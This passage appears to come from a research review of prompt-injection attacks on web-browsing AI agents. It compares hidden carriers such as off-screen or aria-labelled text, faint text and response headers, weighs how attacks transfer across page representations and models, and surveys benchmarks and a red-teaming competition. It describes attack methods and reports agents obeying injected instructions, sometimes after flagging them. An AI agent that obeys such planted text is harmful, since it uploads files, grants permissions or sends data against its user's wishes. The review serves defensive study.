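| `display: none` or `visibility: hidden` | No | No |
| Full transparency (`opacity: 0`) | Yes | No |
| Placed off screen or behind another element | Yes | No |
| `aria-hidden="true"` | No | Yes |

Under these rules, an agent that reads the accessibility tree can receive text that neither its user nor a screenshot-only agent can see. The rules are useful because websites often place text off screen for screen readers to announce. *Not an A11y* (2026) describes a similar risk on Android phones, where the tree may expose hidden interface text to an agent.

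Frameworks can remove elements from the browser's tree before the agent reads it. The test software in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), for example, removes every element that is off screen or covered. An off-screen injection would therefore reach an agent that reads the unfiltered tree but not one that uses this software, even if both use the same browser and model.

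Text removed from the accessibility tree can still appear in it as the name of another element. The `aria-labelledby` attribute lets one element take its name from another, even when the other is hidden. In W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*, a heading styled `display: none` is absent from the tree, but its words appear there as the name of a second heading. *Accessible name computation in Chromium chapter III* (2023), by Igalia, a company that works on browser code, notes that Firefox used to include some `aria-hidden` text in such names when Chromium did not. An injection could therefore reach an agent in one browser and not in another.

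The last row of the table is the reverse case, where text is on the screen but not in the tree. This happens on ordinary pages. For example, the prompt "Your answer" in the form field in *Building Browser Agents* is marked `aria-hidden`, so a person would see it but a screen reader would skip it.

A button can also have an accessible label, which the browser normally uses as the button's name instead of the words printed on it. The kettle page's button could therefore read "Buy" in the screenshot and have a different name in the tree. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ* advised website owners to add descriptive labels because ChatGPT Atlas, a browser OpenAI has since retired, used them to interpret pages.

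### Titles and addresses

Many agents receive the page's title and address, which are easy to overlook because neither is shown on the page itself. BrowserGym's observations include the titles and addresses of all open tabs, so an agent could get them as text even if it otherwise reads only screenshots.

Forum users write the titles of their own posts. In the accessibility tree printed by Kolluri and colleagues, one post's title appears as the tab name, the page name and a heading, and again, with hyphens between the words, in the page's address and two links. The user who wrote the title therefore put the same words in six places in the model's input without access to the site's code.

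When an image or link has no accessible name, *Region4Web* inserts the address of the image or link instead, so text in a file name can also reach the model.

*Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic's 2025 account of its browser extension, describes tests of attacks through hidden form fields, URL text and tab titles. On four attack types specific to browsers, new defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. These figures combine all four types, so they do not show how well attacks through tab titles or URLs worked on their own.

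### When nothing arrives

If delivery is zero, a failed attack gives no information about the model's resistance.

*Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) shows how easily a comparison could go wrong. It tested web-page summaries with eight carriers:

- a `display: none` element
- an HTML comment
- a script
- an encoded custom attribute
- an accessible label
- a `<meta>` tag
- a fully transparent element
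- alt text

All eight are reasonable choices for a model that reads HTML. An unfiltered accessibility tree would contain at most three of them (the label, the transparent text and the alt text), and a screenshot would normally contain none.

Suppose a researcher collected 80 injections that worked on an HTML agent, ten for each carrier, and tried them on two other agents running the same model. At most 30 of the 80 (37.5%) could transfer to the agent that reads the accessibility tree, and none could transfer to the screenshot-only agent, even if the model obeyed every instruction it read. Reporting that screenshot-only agents "resist" these attacks would therefore be a mistake. The researcher would need to move the injections to a carrier that reaches all three agents to learn anything about the model from the comparison.

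Korgul and colleagues avoided this problem in TRAP by using the accessibility tree, which they chose partly because it guarantees that the injected content appears in the agent's input exactly as written. This guarantee covers the fields they used but would not cover an HTML comment or a `<meta>` tag.

Tests of finished products are harder to interpret because outsiders can't see what the model receives. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published in October 2025 by Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave, covers several rival AI browsers. It describes one of them, Fellou, as showing some resistance to hidden instructions but treating visible page text as trusted. Fellou sent that text to its model even when the user had only asked it to open the page. The model may have recognised hidden instructions and ignored them. Equally, Fellou may have passed on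 only the visible text, in which case the model's resistance to hidden instructions was never tested.

Injections in visible text are the most likely to reach every type of agent. In the kettle table, the only rows without a "no" are the review, the pale text and the text at the bottom of the page, all of which are ordinary page text. The review is the most reliable of the three for an attacker because the agent doesn't have to scroll or make out faint text to read it.

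Visible text is also among the few parts of a page that the usual attacker controls. A customer can write a review and perhaps upload a photo with text in it. Some sites also let the customer describe the photo, and may use the description as alt text. Headers, comments, `<meta>` tags and styles normally belong to the site's owner. The drawback of visible text for an attacker is that the user might read it.

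### Text too faint for people

Pale text could remove that drawback if models can read what people miss. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this on phones in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*. Their app drew a harmless sentence over the whole screen at five opacity levels between 2% and 20%, and they checked whether six models could extract it from a screenshot. Each model had 20 trials at each level.

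GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V succeeded in every trial. The worst result was 18 out of 20, for the small AutoGLM-Phone model at 2% opacity. Only four of the 600 trials failed. Based on earlier research, the paper assumes that people typically fail to notice text below about 5% opacity.

These results show only whether the models could read the sentence. It did not ask them to do anything, so whether they would follow instructions written this way remains untested. The results also come from phone screenshots. A web page can make text just as faint, but a web agent's framework might shrink or compress the screenshot before the model receives it, which could erase such slight differences in colour.

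Chaikin and Sahib had already found a case in a browser, Perplexity's Comet, which let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. They hid instructions in faint light-blue text on a yellow background, and Comet's assistant read the instructions and treated them as commands. They demonstrated the attack but did not give a success rate.

Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet was using text recognition software to extract the words, but could not confirm it because Comet's code is not public. If an agent works this way, words in an image can reach its model as plain text, and the "no" entries in that row of the kettle table don't apply to it. Attacks that alter an image's pixels without forming words would still work only if the model receives the image.

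### Where injections are on the web today

Khodayari and colleagues' search of 1.2 billion web addresses gives some idea of which carriers people use. They looked for 3,963 known phrases, added results from two databases of internet-connected servers, and reviewed 31,206 matches. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. For injections in ordinary HTML elements, they opened the pages in a browser in January 2026 to check whether the text was visible.

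| Location | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Response headers | 7,887 | 51.3% |
| Structured data (mostly product or article details for search engines) | 1,996 | 13.0% |
| Comments | 675 | 4.4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1.4% |
| HTML elements, not visible | 2,703 | 17.6% |
| HTML elements, visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| HTML elements, removed or unreachable when checked | 1,669 | 10.8% |

The first four rows are channels that browsers never render on the page, and they account for about 70% of the injections. Including concealed HTML elements raises the hidden share to between 87% and 88%. Only 236 injections were visible. About a fifth of the collection came from the two server databases, which the researchers searched specifically for injections, so these shares may not be representative of the web as a whole.

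The counts give a rough upper limit on how many of these injections could reach each type of agent. For an agent reading raw HTML, the limit is the 7,216 (47%) found in response bodies. For an agent reading an unfiltered accessibility tree, it is about 17%, which includes visible and concealed elements except for 281 that used `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`.

Counting only the visible injections gives 1.5% for a screenshot-only agent. That is probably too low, because Khodayari and colleagues counted text as concealed if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1. Text can fail this standard accessibility threshold and still be legible, as mid-grey text on white does. They flagged 2,397 injections for colour or contrast, and the phone experiment suggests that models could read many of them. They also flagged 1,802 for lying outside the viewport, but an agent might find some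 of these by scrolling.

The techniques overlap, so adding these numbers would count many injections twice. Subtracting the injections that a screenshot can't show is safer. At least 1,358 of the 2,703 concealed injections used text one pixel high or smaller, which no model could read at normal size. That leaves at most 1,345, so with the 236 visible ones, a screenshot could show at most 1,581 injections, or about 10%. Another element covered 1,860 of the concealed injections. If all of those elements were opaque, the limit falls to about 7%.

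The 1,669 injections that nobody could check add some uncertainty. If they were like the rest of the HTML injections, the upper limit would rise from 10% to about 16%, but at least five in six injections would still never reach a screenshot-only agent.

This estimate covers only injections written as text in the page's code or headers. The search could not detect words inside images, so these data don't show how common image-based injections are. In the kettle table, words inside images are the only carrier that reaches screenshots but no text representation.

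## The same injection under different page representations

An injection that reaches two agents may still hijack only one of them, because the form of a page also affects whether the model follows the injected instructions and whether the agent can carry them out. The cleanest test would show the same injections to the same model in two representations and compare the results case by case. Four studies come close to this. One compares several text forms of a page, one adds a screenshot to the accessibility tree, and two run a model as both a hybrid agent and a screenshot-only agent. All four report a success rate for each representation but not which injections succeeded in both, so their results give only a range for how much transfer occurred.

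### One page in four text forms

Khodayari and colleagues held the most fixed. From the injections they had found on the web, they drew 100 with different wordings, each on its own page. They then gave every page to 13 models in four forms:

- plain text, made by stripping the tags from the HTML
- HTML
- the raw response, which adds the response headers
- a snapshot, which is a structured text outline of the rendered page, much like an accessibility tree

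The model's task was always to summarise the page. The researchers read all 5,200 answers and counted a model as compliant if it followed the injection instead of summarising.

| Representation | Compliant runs, of 1,300 | Compliance | Runs that failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 51 | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 14 | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 14 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 2 | 0.2% | 25.8% |

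(The paper gives percentages and a total of 81 compliant runs, and the counts follow from these.)

The errors happened because some HTML pages and raw responses were too long for some models to process. A model that can't process a page hasn't resisted the injection, so a small part of HTML's apparent safety comes from these failures. Excluding the failed runs raises compliance on HTML only from 1.1% to 1.4% and barely changes the other figures. To close the gap, models would have had to obey the injection in 14% of the 264 failed HTML runs, about ten times the rate in the runs that worked.

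The gap is also wider for larger models. The three smallest, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, produced 24 of the 51 compliant runs on plain text and 26 of the 30 on the other three forms. The other ten models complied in 27 of 1,000 runs on plain text and 4 of 3,000 on the other forms.

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the markup. Most injections on the web are hidden from human readers, and the HTML shows when a sentence is in a comment or has a font size of zero. Plain text removes these signs, so the injection looks like any other sentence. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that HTML is much longer than plain text, which makes the injection a smaller part of the model's input.

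The page forms also differed in which injections they delivered. An injection in a response header appears only in the raw response, and one in a `<meta>` tag is lost when the tags are removed. Each form's rate was calculated over all 100 pages, whether or not the injection survived the conversion. This strengthens the main result for plain text, because if some injections never reached the models, the models obeyed more than 3.9% of those that did. The tie between HTML and the snapshot is less certain. A snapshot omits text styled `display: none`, so models may have obeyed a larger share of the injections they received in snapshots than in HTML.

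In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read, placed each one in a rewritten page, and produced that page as HTML, Markdown (text with light formatting marks), an accessibility tree and a screenshot. A language model then checked whether the injection appeared in all four. If any version lacked it, they moved the injection elsewhere on the page, and discarded the page after three failed attempts.

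They used these pages mainly to test detection, by asking models whether a page contained an injection. The next table shows how often four of the models reported an injection on attacked pages and on clean copies of them. The shares for attacked pages are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Model | HTML: attacked / clean | Markdown: attacked / clean | Accessibility tree: attacked / clean |
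|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14% | 97% / 15% | 96% / 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 23% | 98% / 19% | 98% / 18% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95% / 48% | 72% / 29% | 90% / 39% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% / 30% | 62% / 15% | 74% / 35% |

Page format made almost no difference for the two strong models. The two weaker ones missed more injections in Markdown but also raised fewer false alarms there, so they may just be more likely to flag anything that looks like code.

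This fits the explanation based on hidden text. Every injection had to appear in the screenshot, so the pages contain few, if any, truly hidden ones that the HTML could expose. If that explanation is right, HTML protects a model against hidden injections but does much less against those in a visible review or comment.

However, detection is only indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues also ran the models as agents and found that some followed injections they had correctly flagged when asked. In six of their runs, Khodayari and colleagues also saw a model point out the injection and follow it anyway.

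Summarising is also an unusually safe task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 17% of cases when Cao and colleagues had it summarise a user's emails, but in 97% when they had it reply to the emails. This is probably because replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send one more looks less out of place. Compliance of 1% to 4% in a summarising test is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would obey while shopping or answering email, and the ranking of the four forms might also differ in those tasks.

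### Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree

Korgul and colleagues tested full agents, but only on a small scale. To justify using the accessibility tree throughout TRAP, they ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the calendar site with the tree alone and with the tree plus a screenshot. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with both. The difference is not statistically significant.

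With so few runs, it could hardly have been. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the screenshot runs from about −6 to +10 percentage points, so the screenshot might have cut the ASR to 3% or doubled it. A standard formula gives the smallest difference that such an experiment would detect four times out of five:

difference ≈ 2.8 × √((p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / n)

Here p1 and p2 are the two success rates and n is the number of runs in each condition. With p1 at 8.7% and n at 105, p2 is about 22%, a difference of 14 points. The experiment could be expected to detect an increase only if the screenshot more than doubled the ASR. Detecting a rise from 9% to 14% would take roughly 630 runs in each condition, which is the size of the whole TRAP pool.

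A case-by-case comparison would have given more information from the same runs. The calendar site has three tasks and 35 injection templates, which make 105 cases, so both conditions seem to have used the same cases. Anywhere from none to all of the 9 injections that worked with the tree alone could be among the 11 that worked with both representations.

The agent also completed the user's task in only 13 runs with the tree and 9 with the screenshot added. An agent that struggles to use a calendar may also be unable to carry out an attacker's instructions. The page representation can itself affect how well an agent performs. *Read More, Think More* (2026), which did not test attacks, switched agents from the accessibility tree to HTML on a set of office tasks. The agents got better at filtering lists and reading charts but worse at filling in forms and ordering from a catalogue, and performance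 tended to drop more for smaller models than for larger ones from the same family. An attack that ends in a form might therefore fail more often on an HTML agent even if that agent is no better at resisting injections. Comparing attack rates across representations requires knowing how often the agent completes ordinary tasks with each one.

Korgul and colleagues write in the main text that they tried screenshots, accessibility trees and full HTML, alone and in combination, and saw very small differences. But the results table in the appendix has only the two conditions above, and they explain there that they ruled out HTML because it uses too many tokens. The agent received the injection as text in both conditions, so the published numbers show the effect of adding a screenshot, but not of replacing the text with one.

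### Claude as a hybrid and a screenshot-only agent

VPI-Bench, the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, includes agents that work from screenshots. Its injections are both visible on the screen and present in the page's HTML, so they can reach any kind of agent. The 306 test cases use imitations of five platforms. On Amazon, Booking and BBC, the injection is a pop-up over a picture of the real site. On Messenger and in the email client, it is a message in a working copy of the interface. The user asks for something ordinary, such as the cheapest pair of glasses, while the injection contains instructions to upload a private file, delete data or send information to a stranger.

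Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent attempted the attacker's task and whether it completed it. The vote matched the researchers' hand labels on 100 logs 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions. The table shows the attempt and completion rates for all eight agents, averaged over three runs. The first two agents worked from screenshots and could also run commands on the computer, and the other six used the Browser Use framework.

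| Agent (attempted % / completed %) | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, screenshot-only | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, screenshot-only | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Browser Use | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
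| GPT-5, Browser Use | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, Browser Use | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Browser Use | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Browser Use | 100 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Browser Use | 100 / 79.0 | 100 / 75.4 | 100 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

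The figures of 51% and 100% are the highest completion rates in each group, and they come from different models on different platforms. Claude Sonnet 3.7 allows a better comparison because it appears in both groups, and neither type of agent has the higher rate on every platform. On Amazon, it completed the attacker's task in every run as a hybrid agent and in 32% of runs as a screenshot-only agent. On Messenger, the rates were 17% for the hybrid agent and 46% for the screenshot-only agent. In the email client, the two were level.

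Even with the model fixed, these gaps can't be attributed to the page representation. The two groups faced different test cases: 219 for the screenshot-only agents, many involving local files and system commands, and 87 for the others, mostly involving files in Google Drive. The Messenger result is based on 13 cases in one group and 10 in the other. The screenshot-only agents also had an extra layer of defence built into Anthropic's framework, and the Browser Use agents had nothing comparable.

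The way the pages were built may also have mattered. The three sites with pop-ups showed a picture of a shop, which contained no real buttons or links. A hybrid agent's element list would therefore contain little except the pop-up's controls, while a screenshot-only agent would see an ordinary shop full of things to click. This could be why the Browser Use agents attempted the attack in 95% to 100% of runs on those sites, but in only 23% to 87% on Messenger and email, where the interface was real.

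Two less prominent results deserve more attention than the headline contrast between 51% and 100%. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't accept images, so it must have read the injections as text, and it attempted the attacks about as often as the models that could also see the page. Cao and colleagues separately tested UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate computers from screenshots. It attempted the attacker's task in 79% of cases on Amazon and 70% on Messenger, but never completed it. These percentages fit the 19 Amazon cases and 10 Messenger cases written for the Browser Use agents (15 of 19 is 78.9%), but not the 60 and 13 cases written for the other group. If UI-TARS did face the same cases as the Browser Use agents, then, except for hybrid Claude, agents that read the page as text, as an image and as both all tried to obey most of the Messenger injections. The models differed, but this is still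 better evidence on visible injections than the headline contrast.

### The same pop-ups with and without an element list

Zhang and colleagues made a tighter comparison in their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI. They ran one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as a hybrid agent in Browser Use and as a screenshot-only agent. Both agents had the same user tasks and faced the same pop-ups on the same ten websites.

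The six pop-ups look like routine notices that check whether the visitor is human, ask the visitor to sign in again, or offer notifications or a browser extension. Each can lead to one of three harmful results: a download, a fake login form, or a page that asks for permission. The button's destination is in the HTML but never appears on the screen. Each agent runs three times on each of 180 pages (ten sites × six pop-ups × three results), for a total of 540 runs. An attack succeeds if the agent requests the file, types something into the login form, or grants the permission.

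Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 89.3% of the hybrid agent's runs and 92.0% of the screenshot-only agent's. The difference is within the range of chance. But the two totals hide opposite results for different kinds of attack, which can be worked out from the published rates:

| | Hybrid | Screenshot-only |
|---|---|---|
| Download (one click) | 180 of 180 (100%) | 161 of 180 (89%) |
| Login or permission (click, then act on a second page) | 302 of 360 (84%) | 336 of 360 (93%) |

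The hybrid agent was more vulnerable when the attack needed only one click and less vulnerable when it also required an action on a second page. A benchmark with only downloads would have ranked the agents in the opposite order from one with only logins.

The hybrid and screenshot-only agents both saw the pop-up's text only in their screenshots, so the element list mainly changed how the hybrid agent clicked. The similar totals show that the list gave little protection. The experiment did not test whether a model is more likely to obey a sentence it receives as text than the same sentence in an image.

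The hybrid agent also had 8 steps per run while the screenshot-only agent had 12, and the pages differed in viewport and login form layout. Because of this last difference, Zhang and colleagues warn that the gaps between the agents can't be attributed to the interface alone.

### Defences that depend on the representation

The two agents came apart once Zhang and colleagues added defences. The table shows the three that made the most difference.

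| Defence | ASR, hybrid | ASR, screenshot-only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| In-Context Defense: four worked examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt | 90.9% | 36.9% |
| DeAction: a second model checks each action against the user's task | 70.4% | 60.9% |
| SnapGuard: a detector inspects each screenshot | 15.9% | 24.3% |

The worked examples did not protect the hybrid agent but prevented more than half of the attacks on the screenshot-only agent, although both used the same model. The examples led the screenshot-only agent to dismiss pop-ups about notifications and browser extensions. It is unclear why they did not work on the hybrid, but the same difference appeared when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on pop-ups from VPI-Bench. With the examples in place, the hybrid again attempted the attack in 98% of runs, while the screenshot-only agent's rate of completed downloads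 fell from 83% to zero.

SnapGuard's results have a simpler explanation in how the hybrid agent's framework draws the page. The detector raises an alarm when a screenshot looks too plain, and uniform borders made the hybrid's screenshots look plainer. An attacker who optimised the pop-up against the detector evaded it, raising the hybrid's ASR from 15.9% to 80.6%.

Whether an attack transfers from one kind of agent to another can therefore depend on a defence that both use. Tests on the screenshot-only agent alone would suggest that the worked examples are a useful defence, which is far from true for the hybrid agent.

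### First responses and finished attacks

Results on the VPI-Bench pop-ups also show that which agent looks more vulnerable can depend on the success criterion. Zhang and colleagues tested their two undefended agents on these pop-ups, which state the attacker's request openly.

| | Hybrid | Screenshot-only |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 98.8% attempted the task (171 runs) | 71.8% clicked in the pop-up first (234 pages) |
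| Completed harm | 35.1% (the same 171 runs) | 82.7% (52 download pages) |

By first response, the hybrid is clearly more vulnerable. By completed harm, it looks less than half as vulnerable as the screenshot-only agent.

In the second row, however, the two agents had very different amounts of work to do. The screenshot-only agent only had to click a download button. The hybrid had to upload a file and, in about two thirds of its runs, also delete or edit a file in Google Drive. It completed 59 of the 63 attacks that asked only for an upload, but just 1 of the 108 that asked for more. On the upload-only attacks, the hybrid's rate of 94% is again higher than the screenshot-only agent's 83%, so the reversal came from the length of the attacker's task rather than from how the agents read the page.

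### How much transfer the rates allow

The success rates still limit how many injections can have worked in both representations. Let S_A and S_B be the shares of the same set of injections that worked in representations A and B. The share that worked in both can't be larger than the smaller of the two. It also can't be less than S_A + S_B − 1, or zero if that is negative, because two groups that add up to more than the whole set must overlap. Dividing these limits by S_A gives the lowest and highest possible transfer rates from A to B.

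| Source → target, same model | ASR on source | ASR on target | Possible transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text → HTML (Khodayari and colleagues) | 3.9% | 1.1% | 0–27% |
| HTML → plain text (Khodayari and colleagues) | 1.1% | 3.9% | 0–100% |
| Tree → tree plus screenshot (Korgul and colleagues) | 8.7% | 10.5% | 0–100% |
| Hybrid → screenshot-only, no defence (Zhang and colleagues) | 89.3% | 92.0% | 91–100% |
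| Hybrid → screenshot-only, worked examples (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.9% | 36.9% | 31–41% |
| Screenshot-only → hybrid, worked examples (Zhang and colleagues) | 36.9% | 90.9% | 75–100% |

VPI-Bench is missing from the table because its two groups of agents faced different cases, so no limits apply.

The first row is the best evidence that changing the representation can stop an injection. At least 37 of the 51 injections that succeeded on plain text failed when the same model read the same page as HTML. Each combination ran only once, so some of the 37 might also have failed on a second try with plain text, and others failed because the page was too long. Most of these injections were probably hidden, so the result has little bearing on the visible reviews and posts that ordinary website users can write.

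With visible injections, by contrast, at least 91% of the pop-ups that hijacked an undefended Qwen3-VL-8B as a hybrid agent would also hijack it as a screenshot-only agent. This near-complete transfer follows entirely from the high success rates. When an attack already works on the target 92% of the time, lift can't exceed 1.09, and success on one agent carries almost no information about the other. Testing whether the two agents share specific weaknesses would require harder attacks, with success rates closer to 50%.

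Together, the four studies suggest that changing the page representation is not a dependable defence against a visible, plainly worded injection, though exposing hidden text does seem to make a model less likely to obey it. The size of these effects is much less certain, because the user's task, the length of the attack and the choice of defence all changed success rates by more than the representation did in the best-controlled comparison of hybrid and screenshot-only agents.

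The most important comparison for transfer has not been made. It would run the same injection on two agents that use the same model, one reading the injection as text and the other only as pixels, and confirm that it reached both. AdaptiveVPI could have included a related test. Zhang and colleagues optimised one set of pop-ups against the hybrid agent and another against the screenshot-only agent, but did not run either set on the other kind of agent. They did run identically worded, unoptimised pop-ups on both, so they could check their existing logs for pop-ups that succeeded on one agent and failed on the other.

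## Plain-language injections across language models

Several large-scale studies have changed the model while keeping the page representation fixed, which is the easier experiment. Most use injections in ordinary language, such as a comment or notice that gives the agent a reason to do something extra.

### Why readable text might carry over

Suppose an attacker adds a notice to a recipe site claiming that visitors must sign in to see the ingredients. The trick works if the agent treats signing in as a step in its task. All the major developers train their models to follow instructions and complete multi-step tasks, so if one model accepts a false step, another may well accept it too. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that shared weaknesses in instruction training explain why some attacks work so widely. *SkillJect* (2026) hid instructions in add-on "skills" for agents rather than in web pages,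 and reused its injections unchanged on other models. It attributes their partial success mainly to presenting a harmful script as a plausible prerequisite.

The notice also doesn't depend on its exact characters. Models split text into short fragments called tokens, and different model families split it differently. A sentence keeps its meaning however it is split, while a string of odd characters tuned to one model's tokens may mean nothing to another model. The sentence also keeps its meaning in a screenshot, as long as the model can read the letters.

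Differences in safety training make transfer less likely. OpenAI trains its production models against GPT-Red, a model built to attack them, and reports a sixfold drop in failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest benchmark of direct injections. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A pretext that GPT-Red has already tried may therefore fail on OpenAI's newer models but still work on another company's.

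Families of chat models also differ in the special markers they use to show where each message begins and ends. If an injection imitates one family's markers to look like a message from the user, models from another family may process those markers as ordinary text.

### The Gray Swan competition

The largest dataset on transfer between models comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent called software tools, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The computer-use scenarios are the closest to web browsing. They used small web interfaces, such as a booking system, with the injection in places such as a sidebar or an advertisement.

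Participants had more help than a real attacker would. They saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to trigger. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and its final reply to the user didn't reveal the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

The injections succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%). Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest at 8.5%. Part of this gap comes from the rule about replies, because when Gemini took the harmful action, its reply also passed about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Opus. Dividing each ASR by these shares shows that Gemini took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts and Opus in 2%. Opus was about eight times less likely than Gemini to take the action, which is a smaller difference than the 17-fold gap in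 ASR.

Tool use had the highest overall ASR (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). But the most vulnerable model, Gemini, and the least vulnerable, Opus, both had their highest ASR on computer use. Gemini's was 16.2%, compared with 8.9% on tool use, and Opus's was 1.1%, compared with 0.6%.

### Rerunning the successful attacks

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on the 13 original models and two additional ones, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with reasoning switched off, but they didn't run the 230 computer-use attacks on models that couldn't process images. The other attacks, more than 90% of the set, came from tool use and coding.

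| Attacks found on | Number | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% on Opus, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the whole set, succeeded against Opus. At least 22 of these were its own, because its rerun rate was at least 50%, and at least 18 came from Sonnet. That leaves at most about 27 successes, or 1%, among the 2,485 attacks from all the other models.

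Many of the attacks found on Qwen, a weaker model, may still have worked on at least one closed model (one whose developer doesn't release it for download). Gray Swan published 95 Qwen attacks that had failed on every closed model, but these were about a third of the Qwen attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks that don't work on stronger ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed jailbreaks between open models and similarly found that the largest model resisted most of the prompts that had worked on others.

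Each model here has its own list of attacks, so the asymmetry is not purely arithmetic, as it was in TRAP. The useful comparison is still between different sources on the same target.

Gemini 3 Pro is the best target for this comparison because nobody attacked it in the competition, so success on it played no part in choosing the attacks. Across the whole set, 16% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with at least 44% of the attacks from Opus. With only 44 attacks from Opus, the 95% confidence interval around 44% runs from about 30% to 58%, which is still well above 16%. The interval treats the attacks as independent, but participants often reused their own templates, so it is probably too narrow. Even so, the small sample alone is unlikely to explain why the Opus attacks succeeded so often.

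### Other reasons the Opus attacks might transfer

Participants could switch freely between models, so someone could find a text that worked on Gemini, Grok and GPT-5 before trying it on Opus. If it also worked on Opus, it would enter the Opus list, and its "transfer" to the other three models would partly repeat earlier successes. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so the same text can appear on several models' lists. They acknowledge that copying may have inflated transfer. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is less exposed to this problem, but participants could still have tested the same texts on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

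The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the successes. If only the best of them could break Opus, comparing attacks on Opus with attacks on Qwen partly compares experts with beginners. Comparing attacks by the same people on both models would separate the effect of the attacker's skill from that of the model.

In the competition's two main rounds, participants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 13 are probably easier than average for every model, which could inflate transfer, as easy tasks can in TRAP. Dziemian and colleagues could check this with data they already have by comparing each Opus attack only with other models' attacks on the same scenario.

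About one attempt in 200 worked on Opus, compared with one in 12 on Gemini, so the attacks that worked on Opus may transfer well simply because they are the strongest. To test this, researchers could run the Gemini attacks repeatedly, keep an equally small share that succeed most often, and see whether those transfer just as well.

TRAP uses a fixed set of injections, so nobody could reuse a successful text on other models or save their best work for the hardest target. The injections that worked on GPT-5 still transferred well. The first two explanations, reuse and skill, can't explain that result, but easy tasks and strong injections can. An attack that beats the most resistant model is therefore likely to work against others, but it's much less clear that it exploits a different kind of weakness.

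### Templates and strategies

Some attack templates worked across many scenarios and models with very few changes. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical successful texts that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel and together covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Each attack had to work only on the model and scenario it was submitted for, so the group doesn't show that any single text works on all nine models. The five groups contain 117 attacks, about 4% of the rerun set, and the four groups with the widest reach each came from a single participant.

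The best strategies also depended on the setting. Only one strategy, attaching a harmful shell command to a harmless one, appeared in the top three for more than one of tool use, coding and computer use, so a ranking based on coding agents is a poor guide to what will work on a web agent. The rankings are also fragile, because all but three of the listed strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, and a typical attempt combined about four of them.

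The rerun only weakly supports the idea that differences in message format block transfer. Attacks with fake markup and attacks with invented user messages were both among the top three strategies, with success rates of around 30%. Attacks that imitated the model's own reasoning had ranked first in the competition but succeeded in 27% of reruns, perhaps because models use different formats for their reasoning. The gap is small, and most of the attacks came from less robust models. Many models may react to anything that looks like a message boundary, even if the markers aren't their own.

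### Attacks written for web agents

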